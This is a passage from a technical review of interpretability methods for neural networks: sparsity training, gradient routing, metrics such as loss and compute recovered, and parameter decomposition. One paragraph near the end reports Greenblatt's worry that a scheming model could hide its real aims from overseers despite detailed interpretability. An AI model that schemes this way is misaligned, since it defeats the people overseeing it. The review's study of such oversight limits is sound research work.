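If one neuron has the value 4 and three others have 0, the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), nearly the same as the input. If all four neurons have the value 1, each gets a softmax weight of a quarter, and the output is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature in one neuron therefore passes through almost intact, whereas one spread over many neurons shrinks, without any λ to set.

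Some of the researchers measured readability by looking at passages that strongly activated a neuron. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that covered at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of neurons seemed readable in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the SoLU models. In the largest models, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the difference was smaller, at 33 and 42 per cent. Elhage and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

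Some neurons passed a stronger check, in which their outputs supported the same explanation as their inputs. In a one-layer model, a researcher can calculate a neuron's effect on every possible next token by multiplying weights. One neuron that responded to text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, also raised the probability of the jumbled tokens found in such text.

Models that used SoLU on its own performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalisation step after the SoLU, but this step probably also let the tangled features back in, as explained below.

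### Resembling a decision tree

Wu and colleagues penalise the function a network computes rather than its weights or activations. At intervals during training, they fit a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, to copy the network's current predictions. The penalty is the tree's average path length, the number of questions an input passes through on average. Fitting a tree gives no gradient, so they train a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and use the gradient of that estimate.

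They tested this on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, with up to about 100 hidden units. At a given small tree size, networks trained this way usually predicted better than those trained with L1 or a penalty on squared weights. The trees also let people outside machine learning find fault with a model more directly than most other methods in this section do. An intensive-care doctor thought the tree for predicting who would need mechanical ventilation was sensible, since it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital gave high risks to some young patients with no organ failure, which prompted questions about what the data had left out.

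The tree and the network gave the same output on 81 to 93 per cent of test cases in the real tasks. The network's behaviour on the other 7 to 19 per cent is unexplained, and the tree can't be used to locate that behaviour in the network or decide what to prune, because it describes which outputs follow from which inputs but doesn't show which neurons produce them. The tree suits a developer who wants an approximate summary of a small model, or who is willing to deploy the tree itself.

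### Choosing where the network learns something

In ordinary training, any example can adjust any weight. Gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), lets the developer choose which parts of the network each example can adjust. It multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example during the backward pass, and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

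One experiment used a model of 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. During training, selected words in stories about forests and trees mainly adjusted a set of extra neurons. These neurons were then deleted, and the model was trained very briefly on the other stories. Its loss on forest stories was 1.91, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary model, and further training on forest stories restored the ability almost as slowly as in a model that had never seen any. Its loss on the other stories was also higher, at 1.67 compared with 1.59, but this difference became negligible when forest stories made up 5 per cent of the data instead of 21.

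In their largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on biology text relevant to weapons by 1.69 nats, but it raised the loss on general educational text by 1.94, so the neurons also mattered for much besides virology. They then trained the model on general text for 32 steps, and afterwards on two of the biology examples to see how easily the ability returned. The increases were then 0.18 nats for the biology text and 0.03 for the general text. The ability therefore became separable only after further training, which changed the remaining weights.

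The labels don't have to be complete. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one residual channel, the tokens most closely aligned with that channel also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption, and suggest that once a region has learned something useful for a topic, it helps predict related examples and so learns from those too.

Gradient routing reverses the order of the three-step proposal, because the developer decides before training what to remove and where to put it. The developer then knows which 80 neurons to delete, but not necessarily how they work. The method also doesn't help with an unwanted ability that nobody thought to label.

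### How a penalty can fall while the computation stays the same

A penalty measures something that usually goes with tangled computation, and training will lower it by any change that costs little task loss. Some of these changes leave the computation exactly as it was. The clearest example uses the ReLU, a common nonlinear function that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any positive number c, ReLU(c × z) = c × ReLU(z). Dividing all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the sum) by ten therefore divides its activation by ten, and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten makes up for it. With two inputs that both equal 1, the numbers might be:

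| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 1 and 2 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Bias | −1 | −0.1 |
| Activation | 2 | 0.2 |
| Outgoing weight | 3 | 30 |
| Contribution to the next layer | 6 | 6 |
| L1 penalty on the activation | 2 | 0.2 |
| L1 penalty on the weights and bias | 7 | 30.4 |
| Number of nonzero weights and biases | 4 | 4 |

Rescaling has cut the penalty on activations by 90 per cent, but the network's outputs are unchanged and it is no easier to read. If the neuron responded to three unrelated things before, it still does. Penalising the weights as well discourages this rescaling, because the outgoing weight has grown to 30. Penalising the number of nonzero values is safer still, since rescaling cannot turn a nonzero value into zero.

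But having few active connections doesn't rule out other kinds of tangling. Liu and colleagues trained a small transformer to infer the slope of a line from one example and apply it to a new point. Their penalty left very few active connections, and the diagram made it easy to see which neurons were in use. However, pairs of neurons encoded the slope together, in a nonlinear way, so no single neuron contained it.

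The diagrams in that work also draw every weight, with thickness proportional to size, so connections that seem to be missing may only be too thin to see, and a separate test is needed to find out whether they matter. On one small problem, Liu and colleagues set weights below a threshold to zero, raised the threshold step by step and recorded the loss. Their penalty allowed more pruning for a given loss than L1 alone, so in that case the network was largely as sparse as it looked.

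Networks can evade tree regularisation in a different way. If a hospital's patients fall into one group with a simple pattern and another with a complicated one, the network can reduce the average path length by predicting the same outcome for everyone in one group, because a decision tree needs no questions to reproduce that prediction. Wu and colleagues saw this happen on artificial data when they penalised the sum of the path lengths in two regions, and they warn that a clinical model could ignore a whole group of patients. They therefore penalise only the region with the longest paths, so that simplifying an already simple region doesn't reduce the penalty.

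The estimate of path length is another weak point, because training lowers the estimate and not the path length itself. The second network's estimates get worse as the weights move away from those it was trained on. Wu and colleagues regularly retrain it on recent weights plus random examples, and check that its estimates follow the true path length. Without that check, the penalty could fall only because the estimate had become inaccurate.

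### The features that layer normalisation restored

SoLU is the best-documented case in a large language model. The layer normalisation that Elhage and colleagues added subtracts the average of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. Its output is therefore the same whether the activations that go in are large or small, provided their proportions are the same. For a feature in one neuron and a feature spread over two, this gives:

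| | Feature in one neuron | Feature spread over two |
|---|---|---|
| Before SoLU | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) |
| After layer normalisation | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the spread feature is so weak that someone looking for strong activations would ignore it. Normalisation then gives both sets of values the same overall size (the square root of the sum of squares is 2 in both cases), so later layers can use the spread feature just as easily. This works like the ReLU example, except that no outgoing weight has to grow, so a penalty on weights would not discourage it.

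Elhage and colleagues note that the softmax denominator divides every activation in the layer by the same number, which layer normalisation then cancels. With layer normalisation, a network that uses SoLU therefore computes the same function as one that uses x × eˣ. The suppression that made the neurons look clean changes the activations that researchers inspect, but not the output.

To see whether real models used this route, they compared the passages that activated a neuron before and after normalisation. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, passages that didn't fit were much more common after normalisation than before. The sorting was informal, and he knew which passages came from before normalisation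 and which from after, so this is suggestive evidence about one neuron. But it agrees with their impression of many other neurons. It also fits with performance having recovered as soon as normalisation let spread-out features through.

They concluded that SoLU had made some features easier to read and others harder to find, but they still considered it an improvement because they understood more neurons than before. The tradeoff is worse for someone who plans to prune whatever is unexplained. The hidden features sit in the same neurons as the readable ones, so a researcher who keeps the "left" and "right" neuron also keeps its hidden features, and may believe that the whole neuron has been explained.

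Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had lost confidence in their measure of readability. The measure relied on strong activations, which show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active. This is a poor guide when a design deliberately makes strong activations cleaner. The team later examined the full range of activations in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Gao and colleagues' recipe partly prevents networks from carrying other meanings in weak activations, because it sets most activations to exactly zero and uses a normalisation that keeps them at zero.

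### Choosing a method and spotting evasion

Scale rules out several options for anyone working with a modern language model.

| Method | Largest model tried | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring length | Toy networks | Digit accuracy down from 98.5% to 98.0%; loss on one formula up tenfold |
| Sparse attention | 7 billion parameters | Loss up from 2.24 to 2.29 |
| SoLU with layer normalisation | 50 billion parameters | Equivalent to changing the model's size by 5% or less |
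| Decision trees | About 100 hidden units | Accuracy falls as the tree gets smaller; training takes up to twice as long |
| Gradient routing | 0.7 billion parameters | Loss on general text up 0.03 after deletion and further training |

A developer who already has a large model can start with sparse attention, which makes each attention link clearly open or shut but doesn't untangle the MLP layers. Gradient routing suits a developer who knows what to remove, has labels for some of it, and can train the model again, probably several times, since Cloud and colleagues report that the results are sensitive to the settings. Wiring length and decision trees suit small scientific or medical models. SoLU has by far the best combination of scale and low performance loss, but the main evidence that it improves readability comes from a test that its designers no longer trust.

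If the plan is to prune the remainder, exact zeros are worth their drawbacks because they show which connections are absent. If a network has many tiny weights instead, the researcher has to choose a cutoff, and the rescaling example shows that weight size alone is a bad guide. The product of each activation and its outgoing weight is a better one, because it was 6 both before and after rescaling.

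The clearest sign that a network is evading an interpretability penalty is that the penalty keeps falling while circuits stay the same size at the same task loss. Another is a neuron that seems to respond to one feature when strongly active but to several when weakly active, or to one feature before normalisation but several after it. A sudden improvement in performance after a small design change is also a reason to suspect evasion, since that was the first sign of it with SoLU.

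Researchers can test whether a method keeps information out of part of a network by trying to recover the information from that part. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of digits into 32 numbers, with the digits 0 to 4 routed to one half and 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a separate decoder, which they call a certificate, to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. It reproduced 5 to 9 but gave almost the same blurred image for 0 to 4. If it had produced a recognisable 3, the separation would have failed, even if the two halves had looked separate.

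## Measuring how much of a network its circuits explain

To test premise 2, researchers usually ablate everything they haven't explained and compare the reduced network's performance with the whole network's. The resulting percentage depends so much on the scale that the same reduced network can score 98 per cent on one measure and 27 per cent on another.

### Loss recovered

The most common measure is

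loss recovered = (baseline loss − reduced network's loss) / (baseline loss − whole network's loss)

The baseline stands for having explained nothing. It might be a uniform guess over all tokens, or the network with every activation replaced by its average. A reduced network scores 100 per cent if it does as well as the full network and 0 if it does no better than the baseline. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's recovery score for single weights has the same form, but its baseline is the loss after removing the weight.

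Almost anything scores well on the fraction of loss recovered if the baseline is very bad. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, objects to using this measure for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is an extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few units from a much larger set, in the hope that each unit has a single meaning. To test one, researchers feed the rewritten activations back into the model and measure how much the loss rises. A reply to the post gives an example in which the original model has a loss of 2 nats, inserting the SAE raises it to 3, and setting the activations to zero raises it to 13. The SAE then recovers (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or about 91 per cent, of the loss, although a rise of one nat is an enormous drop in quality for a language model.

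A reader needs the baseline and the original loss to convert the percentage back into an increase in loss, and Bushnaq notes that papers don't always report them. The measure also weights every nat equally, although a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. A model learns common words and basic grammar early, and these account for most of the fall in loss. The forum post *Dmitry's Koan* points out that the statistics of runs of up to three or four tokens account for almost all the difference in loss between an untrained transformer and a large Llama model. A personal computer can tabulate these statistics without training anything, but the table predicts text worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, so it doesn't explain why Llama predicts text so well.

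Gao and colleagues compare the two models' circuit sizes at a fixed task loss. This needs no baseline, but it doesn't show what share of either model has been explained.

### Scores for a single circuit

Researchers who study one behaviour often use a similar ratio with a different measure of performance. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, look at whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, they take the model's score for "are" and subtract its score for "is". These scores, or logits, are the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. They average the difference over many prompts and use mean ablation to calculate two ratios:

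faithfulness score = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole network − everything ablated)

completeness score = (everything except the circuit − everything ablated) / (whole network − everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1 and a completeness score of 0. The first score measures whether the circuit is sufficient and the second whether it is necessary, and a researcher needs both. Suppose a network contains a mechanism and a spare copy that takes over if the first one fails. The logit difference is 4 with either copy present and 0 with neither. A circuit that includes only the first copy has a faithfulness score of 1. But ablating that circuit leaves the spare copy in place, so the completeness score is also 1, the worst possible here, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

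Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect scores on this verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. We can learn a lot from this about how the model handles verb agreement, but very little about how much of the whole model could be explained. The size of the circuit also depends on where researchers look for it. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the outputs that the same MLP layers add to the residual stream.

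Despite its name, the faithfulness score compares outputs, not computations, and averaging can hide differences even in the outputs. If the whole network has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, a circuit with differences of 1 and 7 still gets a faithfulness score of 1, because its average is also 4. The score also depends only on the logits of the two verb forms, so it wouldn't fall if the circuit made an unrelated word more likely than both.

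A circuit can also score highly because it includes unexplained material. An SAE never reproduces a layer's activations exactly, and the difference is called its error term. When Arora and colleagues evaluate circuits made of SAE units, they follow the usual practice of including an error term in the circuit if its effect is large enough. Such a circuit may do well partly because of activations that nobody can interpret, so readers need to know whether error terms were allowed in the circuit to judge a reported score.

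### Pretraining compute recovered

Bushnaq would rather convert the loss into training compute. His measure, pretraining compute recovered, is the percentage of training compute the original model had used when its loss matched the reduced network's. A reduced network that scores 10 per cent predicts text only as well as the original did a tenth of the way through training.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report both loss and compute for a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model they trained at the interpretability company Goodfire. They approximate its weight matrices with thousands of simple pieces called subcomponents and estimate how important each one is for each token. The table shows how the model performs when they keep different amounts of it.

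| What they keep | Loss | Loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the part of the weights they fail to capture | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| The same, with unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

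The losses and compute figures come from Bushnaq and colleagues, but we calculated the loss recovered. Its baseline is a uniform guess over the model's vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, which has a loss of ln(50,277), or 10.83 nats. The loss recovered in the third row, for example, is (10.83 − 2.84) / (10.83 − 2.71), or 98.4 per cent.

The last two columns differ so much because training has diminishing returns. The model reached a loss of 2.84 after 26.9 per cent of its training, so the other 73 per cent of the compute lowered the loss by only 0.13 nats. On the loss scale, that is small compared with the 8 nats that separate the model from a uniform guess.

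A different baseline would change the loss recovered but leave the compute figure alone. Here are the scores that two of the reduced models would get with four baselines, the last two of which are invented:

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Score at a loss of 2.84 | Score at a loss of 3.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decomposed weight matrix set to zero | about 70 | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Uniform guess | 10.83 | 98.4% | 96.2% |
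| Table of token pairs | 5.5 | 95.3% | 88.9% |
| Smaller language model | 3.2 | 73% | 37% |

The figure of 70 is an estimate. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting the weight matrices to zero produces a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, of about 67 nats from the model's original predictions. This is far worse than guessing, presumably because what remains of the model is very confident about the wrong tokens. Using such a poor baseline makes it easy to get a high score.

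### What the compute figure leaves out

The 82.4 per cent in the second row measures how well all the subcomponents together stand in for the original weights. It does not require anybody to have worked out what any of them does, so it is not the share of the model that people understand. It also leaves out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. These matrices hold about 39 million of the 67 million parameters and stay intact in every row of the table.

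The fourth row is closer to the pruning proposal because it removes everything that seems unimportant. It scores only 11.8 per cent, even though the method can choose different subcomponents for every token. A developer who wanted one smaller network would have to choose a single set of subcomponents for all inputs.

Small errors in the loss also change the score considerably near the end of training, where the loss curve is almost flat. A difference of 0.01 nats separates 82.4 per cent from 100, so two sets of test text could easily give noticeably different scores. Scores lower down the scale may be too high, because developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. A model planned from the start to use 27 per cent of the compute would therefore often do better than a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) taken 27 per cent of the way through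 a longer run. Such a planned run would then need less than 27 per cent of the compute to match the reduced model's loss.

Outsiders often don't have the original training curve. They can estimate the compute from published scaling laws, which predict loss from a model's size and training data. But one commenter who replied to Bushnaq says the right curve is typically hard to find, and usually reports the plain change in loss instead. Reporting that change is a sensible minimum, since readers who also know the original loss can calculate other measures from it.

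Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other method with a published compute figure, an SAE with 16 million units that recovered 10 per cent of the training compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Their own method recovers 8 to 27 per cent while removing parts throughout the model, but they warn that comparing the two results assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. If a small model trains long after its loss has nearly stopped falling, a small rise in loss is equivalent to losing a large share of its compute.

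Two networks with the same loss can also have different abilities. An early checkpoint is somewhat worse at many things, whereas a pruned network might match the original at most things but have lost one ability entirely. *Dmitry's Koan* suggests running interpretability experiments on the matching checkpoint as well. If the ability a researcher cares about hasn't appeared by that checkpoint, there is little assurance that an explanation reaching only the same loss covers it. Another contributor to the SAE thread recommends talking to the degraded model to find out how it is worse.

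### Whether an explanation needs to reach 99 per cent

Researchers disagree about how high the explained share has to be. Some of them debate it in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, are sceptical of the field. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, defends it, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, moderates.

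Shlegeris argues that GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement in loss over a mean-ablation baseline. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore recover nearly all the loss without explaining anything that makes GPT-4 smarter than GPT-2. Greenblatt roughly estimates that GPT-4 falls to the level of GPT-3.5 if an explanation recovers less than 98 per cent of the loss, relative to a baseline that uses only the frequencies of tokens or pairs of tokens. He therefore thinks a useful explanation of a large model needs to recover about 99 per cent. Someone who has explained 90 per cent may have explained only abilities that were never a safety concern, and can't tell from the score whether they have.

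If the baseline has a loss of 7.0, the weaker model 2.1 and the stronger model 2.0 (all invented figures), the weaker model recovers (7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 98 per cent, of the stronger one's loss. Nanda suggests measuring how much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 an explanation recovers, which in effect makes the weaker model the baseline. Shlegeris replies that this only rescales the score, and that they would still have to decide how high it should be. He is right about the arithmetic, but the new scale at least gives zero to an explanation that covers no more than the weaker model can do.

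The Goodfire figures support the sceptics. A loss recovered of 98.4 per cent corresponds to only about a quarter of the training compute, in a model far smaller than GPT-4. Goodfire used a real training curve, whereas Greenblatt said he still needed to check his numbers.

Nanda calls the argument compelling but doubts that 99 per cent is necessary. He thinks GPT-4's advantage comes mostly from a few crucial places where it gets something right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong, so explaining those places might be enough. He cites research in which larger models predicted more tokens almost perfectly, instead of improving slightly on all of them, though the models in that research were much smaller than GPT-4. Greenblatt lists a similar hope for the field, which is to explain over 98 per cent of just the components relevant to safety. He worries that nobody can explain those components so precisely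 without also understanding the others.

The last per cent of the loss also contains a lot that nobody needs to explain. *Dmitry’s Koan* gives the example of a quotation from obscure fiction that fans have posted a few dozen times. It may appear in both the training and test text, so a circuit that memorises it lowers the loss on both. The unexplained 1 per cent hardly matters if it consists of such circuits, but we can't tell from the percentage whether it does.

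Nanda also replies that ablation is a clumsy test. Mean ablation can change the scale of the activations that a later normalisation step receives, and if two attention heads normally cancel each other out, ablating one leaves the other unopposed. Some of the lost performance might therefore come from the test and not from a gap in the explanation. Shlegeris sees no reason to reject the simpler reading that the explanation is wrong in some important way. Greenblatt is open, at least in theory, to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation or fitting a linear correction on top of it. A linear correction is the better test, because retraining the rest of the model could also teach it what the explanation missed.

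In practice, explanations fell far short of 99 per cent. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat earlier words. The explanation recovered 77 per cent of the head's effect on loss across ordinary text, but a more specific version recovered only 30 to 40 per cent. Vague explanations tend to score higher on this measure because they leave more of the head's own computation in place. Nanda and Shlegeris also discussed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Shlegeris said at first that this description might be less than 1 per cent of an explanation. When Nanda asked how much of the loss a short program doing the same thing would recover, Shlegeris guessed 10 to 20 per cent, and Greenblatt said this fitted Redwood's own results.

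Commenters on the dialogue disagree about whether better methods would close the gap. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks 99 per cent is a reasonable everyday standard and that researchers should keep working on the unexplained part until they reach it. Rohin Shah replies that with existing methods, a circuit has to include a large fraction of the model to recover 99 per cent. He suspects this is because models really are messy, while Wentworth thinks the methods are just primitive. Training for sparsity is one way to find out who is right, since it changes how messy the model is.

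How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Shah isn't convinced that interpretability needs 99 per cent to be useful, and Habryka gives an example that needs far less. If neurons associated with murder and deception become active when someone asks a model an innocent question, that is informative even if most of the model is not understood. Greenblatt thinks a simple classifier trained on the activations would do this better. According to Wiblin (2025), who interviewed him, Nanda had by July 2025 stopped hoping to reverse-engineer models fully and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many.

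A partial explanation is less acceptable for pruning, because pruning removes everything outside it. If the crucial places that Nanda describes are still unexplained, the pruned model loses them along with the unimportant parts. A developer who plans to deploy that model should therefore look at compute recovered before loss recovered, since compute recovered more closely reflects how much pruning has damaged the model.

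### Why 100 per cent would not be enough

Researchers can easily score 100 per cent without understanding anything. Bushnaq points out that they can reconstruct a network perfectly by using its own neurons. The "explanation" is then the whole network, which recovers all the loss and all the compute. Shlegeris and Nanda agree that even a small circuit isn't an explanation until somebody has said what its nodes and connections mean. An explained share is therefore of little use unless researchers also report how large the explained part is and how well they can describe it.

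A short, readable explanation can also score 100 per cent and still be wrong about the mechanism. A programmer who knows how to add can write a program that matches an addition network on every input without looking at the network. This is less of a worry with language models, because nobody can write a program from scratch that predicts text as well as they do. Someone who recovered most of a language model's compute with rules people can follow would almost certainly have learned a lot from the model.

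Greenblatt doubts that even this would rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. If researchers turned a model into a huge program whose every variable had a clear meaning and roughly the expected effect when changed, they could check each part and still miss a plan that arose from thousands of parts interacting. He thinks interpretability, even if it went well, is unlikely ever to give him enough evidence to lower his estimate of the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten.

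## Raising the explained share

A network's explained share can rise without anyone understanding more of the network, so this section distinguishes coverage from understanding. Coverage is how much of the network's performance the kept parts reproduce. Understanding means being able to say what those parts do, well enough to predict the effects of changing them. Most of the methods below raise coverage faster than understanding.

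### Splitting the weights into pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits a trained model's weight matrices into pieces, called subcomponents, that add up to the originals. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so it computes one number from the incoming activations and writes that number along one fixed direction. For example, if a subcomponent reads with the weights (1, 0, 1) and writes along (2, −1), then for incoming activations (3, 5, 1) it computes 3 + 1 = 4 and writes 4 × (2, −1) = (8, −4). A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so VPD can in principle separate computations that share neurons in superposition.

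There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, and most of them mean nothing. VPD looks for a split in which the model needs only a few subcomponents at any one token. A second network learns to read the model's activations and give every subcomponent an importance value between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the whole subcomponent there, and 0 means that removing any part of it should make no difference. Each round of training has four steps:

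1. For each subcomponent at each token, the program picks a multiplier between the importance value and 1. An importance of 0.6, for example, allows anything from 0.6 to 1.
2. It multiplies the subcomponents by these numbers, adds them up into new weight matrices and runs the model.
3. It measures the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones.
4. It adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce this divergence, along with some penalties.

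The program picks some multipliers at random and others to do as much damage as possible, because unimportant subcomponents should be removable in any combination. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. If a test always removed them together, neither would seem to matter. But removing only one shifts the score by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

This requirement also prevents a decomposition from achieving perfect coverage by acting as a lookup table. Without it, a decomposition could have a separate piece for each training text that reproduced the model's output on that text and counted as unimportant on all others. Under VPD's rule, pieces made for other texts can be switched back on at any time, and they would spoil the output.

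The penalties keep the description short. One penalises total importance, so that the model uses few subcomponents at a time. Another penalises subcomponents that the model uses often, which discourages a single subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. Suppose two jobs each come up on 100 tokens in a batch, and never on the same token. Total importance is 200 whether one subcomponent does both jobs or two subcomponents do one each. The frequency penalty multiplies each subcomponent's number of uses by log₂(1 + number of uses). The total is about 1,530 for the shared subcomponent and 1,332 for the two separate ones, so training favours separating the jobs. Some subcomponents still seem to mix them. One in the finished decomposition responds to female names and passages about women, but also in a range of other contexts, perhaps mostly scientific ones.

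The subcomponents never add up exactly to the original matrix W, so VPD keeps the difference as an explicit leftover:

Δ = W − (sum of the subcomponents)

A penalty keeps Δ small. Δ's importance is always 0, so the predictions should stay the same whether Δ is present, partly present or gone. This pushes whatever the model needs out of Δ and into the subcomponents. It also helps with pruning the remainder, because part of the remainder then has a definite size and training has already included removing it.

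Most of these ideas come from two earlier methods by some of the same researchers. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, each piece took up as much memory as the whole model. Stochastic parameter decomposition used rank-one pieces and random multipliers. Both papers dealt mainly with toy models. VPD added the damaging multipliers and the frequency penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues present it as the first of these methods to decompose a full language model.

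### Ten thousand pieces, about two hundred at a time

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents across 24 attention and MLP matrices in the 67-million-parameter model whose scores appeared earlier. Only 9,972 stayed live, with an average importance above one in a million. The model uses an average of 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent, at each token position. The first layer has 3,709 live subcomponents, while the second has only 848. Coverage is still modest, since keeping only the subcomponents in use at each token recovers 11.8 per cent of the pretraining compute.

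A method can inflate its coverage by adding more specialised pieces. SAEs tend to do this as they grow, replacing one broad unit with several narrow ones. So do transcoders, which are networks that imitate an MLP layer using a large set of rarely active units. To test whether VPD does it too, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders, the number of active units grew roughly in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence that the size of the VPD decomposition reflects something about the model and not just how many subcomponents were available.

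They then checked whether the subcomponents respond to coherent kinds of input. They gave a language model several inputs on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When they ignored importance values below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained one layer at a time, and better than transcoders trained to preserve the original model's final output. Many subcomponents have an obvious theme. In the second layer, for example, one responds to the word "it" and another to words such as "and", "or" and "but".

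VPD also captures attention computations that researchers find hard to describe head by head. One query subcomponent in the second layer is important on 96.7 per cent of tokens, and a matching key subcomponent on 99.8 per cent. Together they make the model attend to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Explaining only the head best known for this behaviour would therefore miss part of the mechanism.

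### How far anyone understands the pieces

As with single weights, knowing when a subcomponent matters doesn't explain what it does. To learn this, Bushnaq and colleagues followed how one subcomponent influences another through the whole model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and they narrowed the subcomponents behind this prediction to 150. They traced the two strongest routes. One carries the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", through attention in the last layer. Removing one subcomponent on this route changes the top prediction to "his". The other route detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

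They do not try to explain the rest of the 150 subcomponents, even though the model is small and is only finishing a five-word sentence. In a similar graph of 158 subcomponents, for closing an angle bracket, they looked closely at one attention subcomponent and couldn't work out what it was predicting. The graphs record only how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular input, not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

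A better sign of understanding is a successful edit. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and rarely elsewhere. They replaced its output direction with one that raises the probability of the letter "o", expecting the model to turn emoticons into surprised faces, and it did. The edit needed no training examples. They also trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a weight matrix, to make the same change. Compared with the manual edit, an adapter trained on 947 examples changed the model's other predictions less. One trained on ten examples changed them less near the emoticons but more on other text. The edit therefore shows some understanding of this subcomponent, though Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose emoticons because so few subcomponents seemed to be involved.

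The importance network, used to estimate which subcomponents the model needs at each token, is another gap because it is itself a transformer that nobody has explained. If its estimates are wrong for an unusual input, the list of subcomponents in use will be wrong for that input, even if people understand every subcomponent on the list.

### The error that sparse features leave behind

Transcoders leave an error term, just as SAEs do. If a layer outputs (3.0, 1.0) and its transcoder outputs (2.6, 1.2), the error is (0.4, −0.2). Passing the transcoder's output to the next layer changes that layer's input, so the next transcoder has to imitate the layer on activations that the original model never produced.

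Researchers can avoid this by adding the error to the circuit as a node. The reconstruction plus the error is exactly the original output, so every later layer behaves as before, and researchers can measure how much of the model's behaviour passes through the error. But computing the error requires running the original layer and subtracting the reconstruction. Someone who wants to prune the network must therefore either keep the whole original layer, including everything unexplained in it, or drop the error and deploy the transcoder in place of the layer, with whatever loss of performance follows.

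Better sparse features may explain some of the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits an SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the original activations can predict and a nonlinear part that it can't. One experiment used an SAE for layer 20 of a Gemma model, with about 16,000 units, of which about 60 were active at a time, and trained a new SAE on each part of its error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less accurately and found less interpretable features than the one trained on the linear part. The size of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activations, which suggests that it contains fewer features that the original SAE had not yet learned.

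If this is right, making SAEs larger should reduce some of the error but perhaps not all of it. Even the linear part of the error is only predictable, not explained. A researcher could immediately improve coverage by adding the linear prediction to the SAE's output, but the matrix that makes the prediction may connect every activation to every other one, which would make it no easier to read than the weights it helps to replace.

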